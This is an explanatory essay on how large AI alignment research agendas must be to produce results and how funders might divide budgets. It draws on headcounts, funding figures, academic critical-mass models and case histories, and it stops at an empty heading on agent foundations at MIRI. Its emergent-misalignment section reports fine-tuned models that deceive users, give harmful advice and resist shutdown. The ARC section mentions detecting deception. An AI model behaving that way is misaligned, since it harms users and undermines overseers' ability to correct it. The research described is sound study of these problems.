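# How large an AI alignment research agenda must be to produce results, and how to divide a small budget among agendas

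## What minimum viable scale means, and how large the alignment budget is

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Several hundred researchers work on it in AI companies, universities, government institutes and small non-profits, and philanthropists pay for much of the work outside the companies. These researchers disagree about what the problem is, so they pursue dozens of research programmes. The minimum viable scale of a programme is the smallest combination of people, computing power and institutional support that gives it a reasonable chance of producing a given kind of result.

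The best way for a funder to divide a budget depends on the minimum viable scale of each agenda. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year in salary and overheads (a round figure for illustration). Then $2.4 million pays for a year of work by either one team of twelve or twelve people working alone on different programmes. The team may spend the whole budget on a bad idea. The twelve people working alone cover twelve ideas, but if each idea needs at least four people to produce results, all twelve projects will fail and the funder will learn almost nothing about the ideas.

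### Framings and agendas

A framing is a view of what the alignment problem consists of, and therefore which subproblems need solving. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three different ideals that machine-learning researchers call alignment. Under "Task Reliability", an AI system is aligned if it does what its developers and users want. Under "Social Judiciousness", it must not create or worsen harmful trends in society. "Takeover Avoidance" concerns future systems capable enough to pursue their own goals against human interests and hide those goals until nobody can interfere.

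An agenda is a connected programme of research questions and methods that follows from a framing and that several people can work on. Agendas can be very different from each other. "Iterative alignment" fits the Task Reliability framing. Its researchers repeatedly adjust a trained model until it produces the outputs they want, which requires large models and the engineers to train them. "Agent foundations" grew out of worries about takeover. Its researchers look for mathematical definitions of agency, optimisation and related concepts, which they hope will help align a superintelligence. A few mathematicians can do this with very little computing power, though they may need years.

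What counts as progress also depends on the framing. Making a language model state fewer falsehoods is a clear gain in Task Reliability, but Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover may object to it because it makes the system more competent without making its goals safer. A funder who backs agendas from both framings therefore can't simply add up their successes.

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the research firm Arb Research, treats an agenda as an abstraction that spans several papers and organisations, held together by similar methods, similar aims or the people who lead it. Some agendas have a clear centre, such as the work on circuits (the small mechanisms inside a neural network) at the AI developer Anthropic. Iterative alignment, by contrast, is "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". Because one group may contribute to four agendas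 and ten groups may share one, an organisation's headcount is a poor guide to how many people work on an agenda.

### Four meanings of "result"

The least demanding result is a first publishable finding, which one capable person can sometimes produce with a small grant. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), an online grant platform's appeal for donations, presents a $143,000 grant from August 2023 as its main success story. Four people giving through the platform used the grant to start Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks and has since merged into a far larger organisation. Because fundraisers pick their best stories, this example shows that $143,000 can be enough, but not how often it is.

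A more ambitious aim is a line of work that others build on. The minimum scale then includes everyone who joins in, not only the founding team, and it depends on how cheaply outsiders can repeat the original experiment. One example is "emergent misalignment", the finding that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in general. Arb Research counted 17 outputs on the subject in the year to November 2025 and noted how quickly this new agenda had grown. If an agenda relies on one group's private tools or on unfamiliar mathematics, its founders have to fund more of the follow-up work themselves or wait for others to join.

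For a developer to adopt an alignment method, the method has to work on the developer's own full-size models without making them much slower or less capable. Someone inside the company also has to want it and maintain it. Part of the cost therefore falls outside the grant, and a team with plenty of researchers may still fail to get its method adopted because it lacks engineers or access to the models.

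Funders rarely list the remaining result as a goal, though it may be worth as much to them: evidence good enough to abandon the agenda. A failure counts as such evidence only if the attempt had a fair chance of succeeding. Let *p* be the funder's initial belief that the agenda is sound and *q* the chance that one attempt succeeds if it is, and assume that an unsound agenda never succeeds. After *n* independent failures the belief falls to

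p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − p)].

A funder might begin with 50% confidence that an agenda can work. If it can, and a properly equipped team has a 30% chance of success per attempt, five failures lower that confidence to 14%, and most funders would stop there. If each attempt instead comes from a lone researcher with a 5% chance, five failures lower it only to 44%. These numbers are invented, but in general, underpowered attempts can fail for years without providing much evidence about whether to quit. Arb Research keeps a "Graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive, but inactivity alone doesn't show that an agenda can't work, since its money may have run out or its leader may have changed jobs.

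A minimum has no meaning until the funder specifies the result it wants and what counts as a "reasonable chance" of getting it. An agenda that needs two people for a one-in-ten chance of a finding may need eight for an even chance. Because people, computing power and support can partly replace one another, the minimum is a set of combinations, any of which would be enough. The efficient scale, the size at which an agenda yields the most expected results per dollar or per researcher, is usually larger than the minimum.

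### Headcount and researcher-years

Staffing figures come in two units that are easy to confuse. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time, or several part-timers who add up to one, and it measures the size of a staff at a given moment. A researcher-year is one researcher working full time for one year, and it measures total effort over time. Twelve people working for one year and three people working for four years both come to twelve researcher-years.

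A minimum scale has to specify both how many people are needed at once and for how long. A one-year grant to a team of twelve, for example, can fund enough people but end before they finish the work. Some work needs several people at once, such as when one person has to keep the training code running while others design experiments and check the results. Other work takes a long time however many people are hired, because a proof may depend on an idea that nobody can hurry, and a doctoral student takes years to become useful. Hiring is slow as well. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that money today is worth more than the same money in two years because organisations need time to expand and plan.

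### How many people work on alignment

The most detailed public headcount, from September 2025, lists 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with a total of 620 FTEs, or about nine each. Technical AI safety is somewhat broader than alignment, since it also covers misuse and security. A separate list of organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy adds 489 FTEs.

The mean of nine people overstates the size of the typical organisation. A recount of the individual entries gives slightly different totals, 67 active organisations and 624 FTEs. The median organisation has five people, and 38 of the 67 have five or fewer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31), Google DeepMind (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29) account for 180 people, more than a quarter of the total. The 20 organisations founded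 in 2024 or 2025 average just over five people, against eleven for the older ones, though many of the newer ones may not have had time to grow.

These figures are rough. The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that his group, listed with 10, has about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, and that the list omits many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. The total also overcounts researchers by including staff at training programmes and shared workspaces, many of whom support research without doing any.

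The choice of which staff to count at the large developers affects the total more than all of this. The count includes 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Arb Research put iterative alignment alone at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", mostly in the teams that refine models after their initial training. Whether the field has 600 people or well over 1,000 depends largely on whether those teams count. The lower figure is more useful to a philanthropist, because grants can't reassign a company's product staff.

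No one seems to have published a 2026 count of the whole field on the same basis. Arb Research's *Methodology* page puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, and a curve fitted to the September 2025 data gives 21% for technical staff. At that rate, the 620 would have grown to about 750 by September 2026. An earlier version of the same curve predicted only 484 for 2025, so this estimate may also be too low, especially as funding has grown much faster than 20%.

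### How much money there is

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the fullest source on funding. Its 1 November 2026 version summarizes thirteen funders, and the entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 (expected), $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
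| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

Several of these numbers are guesses, and Manifund warns that some money is counted twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds an organisation that then makes grants. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate for a programme that also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people, and the foundation has not yet published a list of grants. Without that $250 million, the 2026 total is about $1.6 billion.

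Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies more than half of the expected total. It says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations), and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Manifund's higher figure for 2025 comes from the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, which have a different scope. Neither figure isolates alignment research. Commitments also exceed current spending, because some of the largest grants cover two or three years. Philanthropic money for AI safety appears to have roughly tripled in a year, and an unknown fraction of it, perhaps well under half, pays for work on alignment agendas.

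This budget is small compared with the developers' resources, although the comparison has to rest on staff because the companies don't publish what they spend on safety. In March 2026 the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people in safety roles at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, about 3%, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. xAI did not reply, and the other three called the estimate too low but declined to offer a better one. Even if the true number is three times as high, the four companies employ about ten thousand people in other roles, around sixteen times the entire technical headcount of 2025.

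For the number of agendas it has, the field is shorter of people than of money. Arb Research divided the field into about 70 agendas. Splitting the 2026 total evenly would give each $26 million, enough for 130 researchers at $200,000 each, but the field has only 620 FTEs, or about nine per agenda. Coefficient Giving likewise reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and names its own staff time as the main limit on its growth. Its recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but that there are too few advisers to find and vet projects. Recruiters have reason to stress the shortage. If they are right, though, researchers and grantmakers' attention are scarcer than money, and spreading either too thinly across agendas has the same effect as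 spreading money too thinly.

A minor funder's budget is small in the ordinary sense. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, expects to give about $4 million this year, usually in grants of $10,000 to $150,000. At the illustrative price, that total would fund one team of twelve and eight people working alone for a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a much larger giver, made 88 grants in 2025 averaging about $390,000, or two researcher-years each. Manifund's own platform directed $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, or about $42,000 per project, enough to fund one researcher for about eleven weeks.

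## How group size affects research output in other sciences

Alignment has about 70 agendas and few published costs, so there is little data on how results depend on the number of people. Older sciences have many more groups to compare, and governments have long argued over whether to concentrate research money in the largest. Those who favour concentration often appeal to "critical mass", the size below which a group supposedly can't sustain good research. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) defines the term precisely and estimates the critical mass for about two dozen academic subjects.

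### A model of critical mass

Suppose the average researcher in a subject contributes a strength *a*, which includes talent, equipment, teaching load and everything else that affects one person's work. If colleagues had no effect on one another, a group of N people would have a total strength S = aN, and its strength per head, which Kenna and Berche call quality, would be the same at every size.

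They add a term for communication. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair that communicates adds an average strength *b*:

S = aN + ½bN(N − 1).

Dividing by N gives the quality:

s = (a − b/2) + (b/2)N.

Quality now rises in a straight line as the group grows, because each newcomer brings a possible link with everyone already there.

Nobody can keep up working relationships with an unlimited number of colleagues, so above some size, the breakpoint N_c, the group splits into subgroups. In the model these have an average size of αN_c, where α is a constant for the subject. People go on communicating within their subgroup, and each pair of subgroups adds a strength β. The total is then

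S = aN + ½bN(αN_c − 1) + ½β(N/αN_c)(N/αN_c − 1).

Quality still follows a straight line, but the slope is now β/(2α²N_c²), which is small when N_c is large. With the constants gathered together, the model is

s = a₁ + b₁N if N ≤ N_c,

s = a₂ + b₂N if N ≥ N_c.

The two lines meet at the breakpoint, so N_c = (a₂ − a₁)/(b₁ − b₂).

To get from here to a critical mass, Kenna and Berche ask where a subject should place one more researcher. Total strength is sN, so a small addition gains a₁ + 2b₁N per person in a group below the breakpoint and a₂ + 2b₂N in a group above it. The smaller group gains more if

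a₁ + 2b₁N > a₂ + 2b₂N, that is, if N > (a₂ − a₁)/2(b₁ − b₂) = N_c/2.

They call this size the critical mass, N_k. The factor of a half is easiest to see when quality is flat above the breakpoint (b₂ = 0). Each recruit to a group above the breakpoint then adds exactly the plateau quality to the group's total. Below the breakpoint, the gain from a recruit rises twice as fast with group size as quality does, so it reaches the plateau level at half the breakpoint size.

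The inequality uses the same N on both sides, although the two groups differ in size. This doesn't matter when b₂ is zero, but in some subjects quality keeps rising with size even in large groups. For applied mathematics, *Statistics of statisticians* (Kenna and Berche, 2011) gives a₁ = 5, b₁ = 2.5, a₂ = 32 and b₂ = 0.4, on a quality scale that runs to 100. With those figures, a recruit adds about 64 points to a group of 40, and a smaller group needs about twelve members to gain as much from one, rather than the six the inequality gives.

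*The extensive nature of group quality* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) also considers when to move people from a large group to a smaller one if the number of staff is fixed. If the breakpoint, N_c, is 25 and quality is flat above it, moving one person into a group of five lowers the total, and moving people there raises it only if more than fifteen go together. The total is highest when everybody works in a group of at least 25, so N_c corresponds to an efficient scale. N_k is a rule for placing recruits, and a group below it may still do good work.

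### Estimates from the UK's 2008 research assessment

The data came from the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE), a national peer review that the UK's funding bodies used to share out research money among universities. Each full-time researcher could submit four outputs from January 2001 to July 2007. Expert panels then judged what percentage of each group's work was four-star (world-leading), three-star (internationally excellent), two-star (internationally recognised), one-star (nationally recognised) or below that. Kenna and Berche turned the percentages into a quality score with the weights in the English funding formula:

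s = p₄ + (3/7)p₃ + (1/7)p₂.

For each subject, they fitted the two joined lines to the groups' scores and staff numbers, then halved the breakpoint to get N_k. They deferred statistics and operational research to a separate paper, *Statistics of statisticians*, because the subject's one joint submission, from Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities, distorted the fit until they removed it.

| Subject | Groups | N_k | Variation the fit explains |
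|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer | 29% |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 74% |
| Statistics and operational research | 29 | 9 ± 3 | 60% |
| Biology | 51 | 10.4 ± 1.6 | 54% |
| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 53% |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 28% |
| Computer science, lowest value | 81 | 5.6 ± 2.4 | 41% |
| Computer science, middle value | 81 | 16.3 ± 4.3 | 43% |
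| Computer science, highest value | 81 | 24.6 ± 5.0 | 45% |

The order is roughly what one would expect, since pure mathematicians usually publish alone or in pairs while experimental physicists share equipment. However, some of the individual estimates are weak. Kenna and Berche found no breakpoint in pure mathematics. A single line fitted the data best, with a gentle slope similar to that for large groups in applied mathematics, so they inferred that every pure mathematics group was above the breakpoint. The smallest group had four members, so if the model is right, N_c is at most four and N_k at most two.

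Computer science is the closest of these subjects to most alignment work, and three breakpoints fit its data almost equally well. Kenna and Berche think the subject is a mixture of sub-disciplines with different working habits. That is plausible, but they did not analyze the sub-disciplines separately, so the data don't show whether the lowest breakpoint applies to theorists or the highest to people who build systems. For the lowest breakpoint, they also couldn't reject the hypothesis that the slope is the same on both sides (P = 0.25). They left engineering out because they saw no clear pattern in it.

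A "group" here means everyone a university submitted in a subject. That is often close to a whole department, and its members may work on different problems.

### Is there a threshold in the data?

Berche and colleagues themselves deny that N_k is a sharp cutoff. Their later review, *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015), says that there is clearly no size below which high-quality research is impossible, and that N_k is "not directly perceptible or measurable". It also concedes that many analyses of citation counts have found no evidence for critical mass in the usual sense. The closest evidence that small groups die out comes from chemistry, where no university submitted fewer than ten people. Kenna and Berche infer that most small chemistry groups had already died out, but the RAE data do not record any groups closing.

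Citations and peer review also rank groups differently. In physics, Berche and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between a department's citation score and its RAE quality per head, and they blame the citation score for the mismatch. But the peer-review panels graded more than publications. Kenna and Berche (2010) explain in *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* that the panel for mathematics and computing gave 20% of the weight to the research environment, such as income, studentships and seminars, and 10% to prizes and other marks of esteem. Larger departments tend to have more of these, so the marking scheme may have produced some of the link between size and score.

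The breakpoint is less certain than the small error margins suggest. The significance tests compare two joined lines with one straight line. In most subjects they give good evidence that the relation bends, but they don't show whether it bends at one point or gradually. When Kenna and Berche fitted a logarithmic curve to the applied mathematics groups, it explained 72.8% of the variation, against 74.2% for the joined lines, with one fewer adjustable constant. For statistics and operational research, a cubic curve did slightly better than the joined lines (61.1% against 60.3%). Kenna and Berche prefer their own model because its constants have a meaning, and they say they know of no way to get a critical mass from the smooth curves. Their model calculates critical mass as half the breakpoint, N_c, and a smooth curve has no breakpoint.

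All the scores describe a single period, so they also don't show whether size improves quality or quality leads to growth. Good groups attract money and recruits, so they may be large because they are good. Kenna and Berche argue that if quality were the main cause of growth, quality would keep rising with size towards the maximum score of 100. Instead, the curve levelled off, and the best groups reached about half the maximum. Kenna and Berche accept that success causes some growth, but only as a secondary effect.

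This reply is weak, because growth through success also has limits. Department size depends on student numbers, buildings and the supply of strong candidates as well. A successful department may hire all the outstanding people it can attract, then keep hiring to cover its teaching. Across many departments, quality would then rise with size and level off, even if conversation among colleagues contributed nothing. Separating the explanations would require following groups that grew or shrank for outside reasons, such as a change in student numbers, and Kenna and Berche did not follow any group over time. Their comparison with French assessments can't separate them either, because it covered only ten traditional universities and yielded no measurable breakpoint.

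University Alliance, a group of 23 British universities, drew the opposite conclusion from the same exercise. Its *Funding research excellence* (2011) claims to show "conclusively that quality is a driver of scale and not vice-versa". The group was arguing against policies that favoured size, and data from a single point in time can't show whether it or Kenna and Berche are right about which causes which. According to Times Higher Education's *Research funding*, the study found that smaller units usually had lower citation scores, but that the very largest did no better than those of around median size. It also suggested that any critical mass was probably small and varied by subject. The two sides therefore roughly agree about how quality varies with size, but disagree about what a funder would achieve by making a small group bigger.

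### What an individual laboratory gains from more people

The older literature on single research groups gives little support to the idea that a particular size maximises output per head. Cohen (1991), in *Size, Age and Productivity of Scientific and Technical Research Groups*, reviewed studies from various fields and found no reliable evidence of such a size. He concluded that average output was directly proportional to group size. If so, twelve people produce about as much in one group as they would split into three.

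Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, collected newer data on UK biology. They emailed 2,849 group leaders in departments that had taken part in the 2008 assessment and asked how many students, postdoctoral researchers, technicians and others they employed. Of these leaders, 398 (about one in seven) replied and had been at the same university for five years. Their groups had an average of 7.3 members, including the leader, and published an average of 22 papers over those years.

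Larger groups published more papers, but the number of papers grew more slowly than group size. Doubling a group's size was associated with about 48% more papers (a log-log slope of 0.57). Size explained less than a fifth of the variation in the number of papers. It was even more weakly related to the journals' impact factor (a slope of 0.10) and to citations per year (0.12).

A plain straight line described the raw numbers well:

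papers over five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader).

A leader without any staff would have about ten papers, and each additional member was associated with about two more. Cook and colleagues tried a quadratic term and an exponential curve, but neither improved the fit significantly. They found no sign of a minimum size or of wasted effort in larger groups. Output per head fell as groups grew because a group has only one leader, who seems to contribute far more than anyone else. Each postdoctoral researcher was associated with 3.5 extra papers and each doctoral student with 1.5.

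By this formula, one leader with eleven staff would publish about 31 papers in five years. Twelve people split into three groups, each with a leader and three staff, would publish about 47. Cook and colleagues therefore favour funding more leaders with small groups, unless a staff member costs less than a fifth as much as a leader. They admit that hiring more leaders would lower the average quality of leaders and that some research may need a large group.

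Papers are a crude measure of results, and the average paper in the sample had more than nine authors, many of them from other groups. When Cook and colleagues counted only papers on which the leader was first or last author, the usual positions for whoever ran the project, the slope was almost the same (0.56). Selection bias is a more serious problem for estimating a minimum group size, because the leaders who replied had all kept a post for at least five years. A group that failed because it was too small would not be in the data.

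These results are compatible with the increasing returns in Kenna and Berche's model because the two studies measure group size differently. Each biology laboratory sits in a department, where its members can borrow equipment and get advice from other laboratories. A department could therefore gain from having twenty leaders even if each leader gained little from a twentieth assistant.

### Small teams and disruptive work

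A count of papers doesn't distinguish new directions from additions to old ones. A funder of a young field may care most about new directions, and for several years the best-known evidence suggested that small teams were better at finding them. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, used a "disruption index" to compare teams across 65 million papers, patents and software projects. The journal *Nature* published the work in 2019. For a given paper F, the index is

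D = (N_F − N_B)/(N_F + N_B + N_R).

N_F is the number of later papers that cite F but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite F and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not F. A score near +1 means that later papers almost always cite F without the work it built on, while a score near −1 means that they almost always cite the two together.

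Larger teams' work had slightly more impact, but disruption fell with each additional member, most steeply among high-impact papers. Wu and colleagues noted that part of the difference surely came from large and small teams having different topics, research designs and resources.

Later critics pointed out that a long reference list lowers a paper's score on the index, whatever the paper's content, because it gives later authors more chances to cite one of the references. Larger teams cite more references. In an October preprint, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) examined 47 million papers. They found that the average index fell steeply as reference lists grew longer, turned negative at about eleven references and levelled off near zero after about thirty.

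They then deleted references at random from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. With this change, disruption rose with team size instead of falling. They also built a new measure that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

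Members of the original group had already defended their finding in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), which reports that the negative link remains after accounting for reference length, citation impact and historical time. The paper adds that counting only the first five years of citations can make the link look positive, because small teams' contributions often take a decade or more to show. A short citation period doesn't explain Huang and Xie's reversal, which appeared with periods of two, five, ten, twenty and thirty years and with no limit.

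The reversal isn't secure either. Deleting references changes which earlier works count as a paper's predecessors. Given a random Nobel paper and a random ordinary paper, the new measure ranks the Nobel paper higher 98% of the time, against 73% for the old index. But a paper scores highly on the new measure by collecting far more citations than its references did, so the measure may partly reward popularity, and larger teams' papers tend to get more citations. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive. Because the sign of the effect depends on how one handles reference lists, a funder has no good reason to favour small or large teams for the sake of originality.

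### How much of this applies to alignment

A rough way to apply these figures is to match each alignment agenda to an academic subject. Agent foundations looks like mathematics, which would suggest a group of about two to six people. Experiments on large models look more like laboratory science or the practical side of computer science, which would suggest ten to twenty-five. The median organisation in the September 2025 headcount had five people, so by this measure most theory groups would be large enough and most experimental groups would be too small.

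The comparison is only an analogy, and even the headcounts are not directly comparable. The RAE counted the academics a university submitted, mostly permanent staff, and left out most of the students and assistants who worked for them. If every academic in a biology department of N_k = 10.4 led a group of the average size Cook and colleagues found, the department would contain about 75 people. The alignment headcount is meant to include all technical staff, so an experimental organisation of ten is much smaller than a biology "group" of ten.

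The academic figures may be too low for alignment, because a university provides buildings, equipment, administrators and a supply of students, most of which a new non-profit has to buy. They may also be too high, because academics spend much of their time teaching, and full-time researchers might manage with fewer colleagues. Experiments on models also depend on computing power and access to the models, and more staff can't make up for a lack of either. Alignment researchers don't agree on what good work is, which the RAE panels could at least try to do, so there is no comparable score to use in looking for a breakpoint.

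The distinction between a team and the researchers around it is more useful than any of the numbers. If Cook and colleagues' pattern holds in alignment, a funder with twelve experimental researchers should split them into three teams, provided there are three capable people to lead them. If Kenna and Berche are right about communication, those teams will do better with colleagues near enough to talk to regularly. Housing the three teams in one building would satisfy both conditions and cost much less than adding four people to each team.

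## How many people alignment agendas have needed

Rough estimates of full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff exist for most alignment research agendas, though nobody grades the research as the RAE panels graded British universities. The estimates come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third and latest annual edition, which also collects papers and blog posts from the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts them by agenda. The table shows nine of these agendas, and its last column divides the number of listed outputs by the top and bottom of the staffing range.

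| Agenda | What its researchers do | FTEs | Listed outputs | Outputs per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | Study how brain circuits produce social and moral instincts, for possible use in AI | 1–5 | 6 | 1.2–6 |
| Scientist AI | Design a system that models the world without acting in it as an agent | 1–10 | 2 | 0.2–2 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predict a neural network's rare behaviour from its internal workings | 1–10 | 5 | 0.5–5 |
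| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 | 4 | 0.2–2 |
| Developmental interpretability | Study how structure forms inside a network during training | 10–50 | 14 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Emergent misalignment | Study how training on one bad behaviour spreads to others | 10–50 | 17 | 0.3–1.7 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools for reading a model's internals to particular safety problems | 30–60 | 3 | 0.05–0.1 |
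| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into separate, readable concepts | 50–100 | 44 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out which algorithm a network runs, part by part | 100–200 | 33 | 0.2–0.3 |

The Scientist AI range predates later funding for LawZero, the non-profit that is developing the idea.

### How far to trust the numbers

Arb Research explains how it gathered and sorted the papers, but not how it estimated staff. The compilers used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry and admit that they lack specialist knowledge of nearly all the work. They asked ten friends to review the draft and fifty researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise. Many of the staff ranges look like size brackets, since ten agendas have "1–10" and eleven have "10–50".

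Such brackets are too wide to show how small an agenda can be and still produce results. An agenda with one person and an agenda with ten get the same entry, although a funder would treat them very differently. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) gave 1–10 FTEs for Dovetail, Alex Altair's agent foundations group. Altair commented that the true figure was 2, averaged over the year.

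The ranges for large agendas are narrower in proportion, but Arb Research lists some people under several agendas and doesn't say whether it divided their time among them. Its entries for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" list the same ten people and give the same range of 30–60 FTEs. The ranges for all fourteen interpretability agendas add up to 384–934 FTEs, whereas the September 2025 headcount includes only 122 people in organisations it classes as interpretability groups. Part of the gap arises because the headcount puts Google DeepMind's staff in another category and misses many academics, and the rest is probably due to double counting.

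The output counts favour work that is easy to publish. Arb Research searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, added the papers of about 120 known researchers, and read the main alignment forums. It left out private documents, and it concedes that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. This method captures sparse coding well, because a student can take a freely available model, change one detail of the standard technique and report whether the result improved. Someone who spends a year on a definition of agency that turns out not to work may have nothing to submit.

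Each output also counts as one, however much work went into it. Of the three outputs that *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists for pragmatic interpretability, one has 35 authors, while many outputs in other agendas are blog posts by one person. Some outputs are only loosely related to the agenda they are listed under. Steven Byrnes is the only researcher named under brain-like AGI safety, but other people wrote at least three of its six outputs. One of the two outputs for Scientist AI is a paper by a different set of authors on the pitfalls of AI systems that automate research. A reader from the research company AE Studio also found that three of the listed outputs had working links but nonexistent titles, which Arb Research has since corrected.

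The last column of the table is therefore a poor measure of productivity. Small agendas appear to produce more per head, as small laboratories did in Cook and colleagues' data, but miscounting a small agenda by two or three people would be enough to create or remove the pattern. The table does show that an agenda can stay active for a year with very few people. Histories of particular agendas better show what those people achieved.

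### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a finished language model, which means training it a little further, on a small set of examples of one narrow antisocial task. The model might then deceive users, give harmful advice, resist being shut down or express sympathy for extremists, although nobody had trained it to do any of these things. Several of the researchers belonged to Truthful AI, a group led by Owain Evans that had three people in the September 2025 headcount.

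Other researchers took up the finding almost at once. Arb Research lists seventeen outputs for the year, including the original paper, with fifteen different first authors. Some researchers repeated the effect with other training tasks, such as cheating at harmless exercises or adopting particular aesthetic preferences. Others looked for its cause inside the model, and a team at OpenAI linked it to internal features that correspond to a persona. There were also critics, one of whom treated the effect as a form of sensitivity to prompts. Betley and Daniel Tan also published a list of open problems, which made it easier for newcomers to find a project.

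Arb Research puts the agenda's funding at more than $1 million, from Coefficient Giving, and gives no separate figure for computing. Computing was probably a small part of the cost, since fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train the original model, and the model's developer had already paid for that training. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, one of the follow-up papers, had two authors. If the grants totaled close to $1 million, they would pay for about five researcher-years at the earlier illustrative price of $200,000 each. The staffing range starts at ten FTEs, so many of the people involved probably had other employers or funders.

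This is the best available example of a small team starting a large agenda. The 10–50 FTEs in the table can't be the agenda's minimum, because most of those people joined in response to the first result.

### Developmental interpretability at Timaeus

Timaeus started with the $143,000 grant of August 2023, enough to pay one researcher for about eight and a half months at the illustrative price. Two years later it had eight people. Its founders wanted to know whether the structures that form inside a network during training leave detectable traces, which would let researchers notice a dangerous capability or a bad value as it forms. Their main tool is singular learning theory, an existing branch of mathematical statistics that describes the shape of the set of a model's best solutions.

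The researchers started from an existing theory, which saved them years of groundwork, and they could test it on small networks. Some of the work uses transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained only to solve simple regression problems, and some uses small language models. A group can run such experiments without an AI developer's help. These experiments don't settle whether the methods also work on the largest models, and testing that costs more.

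Arb Research names Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds as funders of the agenda, and lists fourteen outputs for it in the year to November 2025. It also lists people from the agenda under data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, and under data filtering, which removes harmful material before training. A theory about training turned out to be useful in neighbouring agendas, which gave the group more ways to show results than its original question did. Arb Research lists Dmitry Vaintrob and Joar Skalse among the agenda's critics. Skalse's objections date from 2023, the year the group began.

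Timaeus grew from a first grant to an established group in about two years, before its merger. The grant alone would not have paid for that growth, so a funder who gave the first $143,000 was in effect betting that others would supply the rest.

### Theory at the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded in 2021, had four people in the September 2025 headcount. If it had always been that size, it would have used about sixteen researcher-years by then, or $3.2 million at the illustrative price. Its theorists want mathematical explanations of a neural network's behaviour that are good enough to predict what it will do on untried inputs.

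The usual way to estimate how often a network misbehaves is to sample: run it on many inputs and count. This works badly for rare events. If a model does something disastrous on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random trials is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Ten thousand trials give only a 1% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in a million inputs. ARC's researchers hope to estimate how likely such faults are from the network's structure instead. They also want to detect when a model produces a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason, which could be a sign of deception.

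According to Arb Research, the current target is a method whose predictions are provably at least as accurate as sampling. This gives the theory a test that outsiders can understand, which is whether the estimate from the structure matches sampling. The researchers had not reached the target by late 2025, four years after ARC began. By then, David Matolcsi had published a critique, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

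Few outsiders can contribute to this kind of work, although some do. ARC's Eric Neyman proposed a conjecture in computational complexity, the mathematics of how hard problems are to compute. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson then wrote a paper about how it applies to very wide neural networks. Turning part of an agenda into a precise conjecture lets mathematicians work on it without accepting, or even knowing, the rest of the programme. Even so, Arb Research lists only five outputs for the agenda, and one of them is Matolcsi's critique.

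### Agent foundations at MIRI

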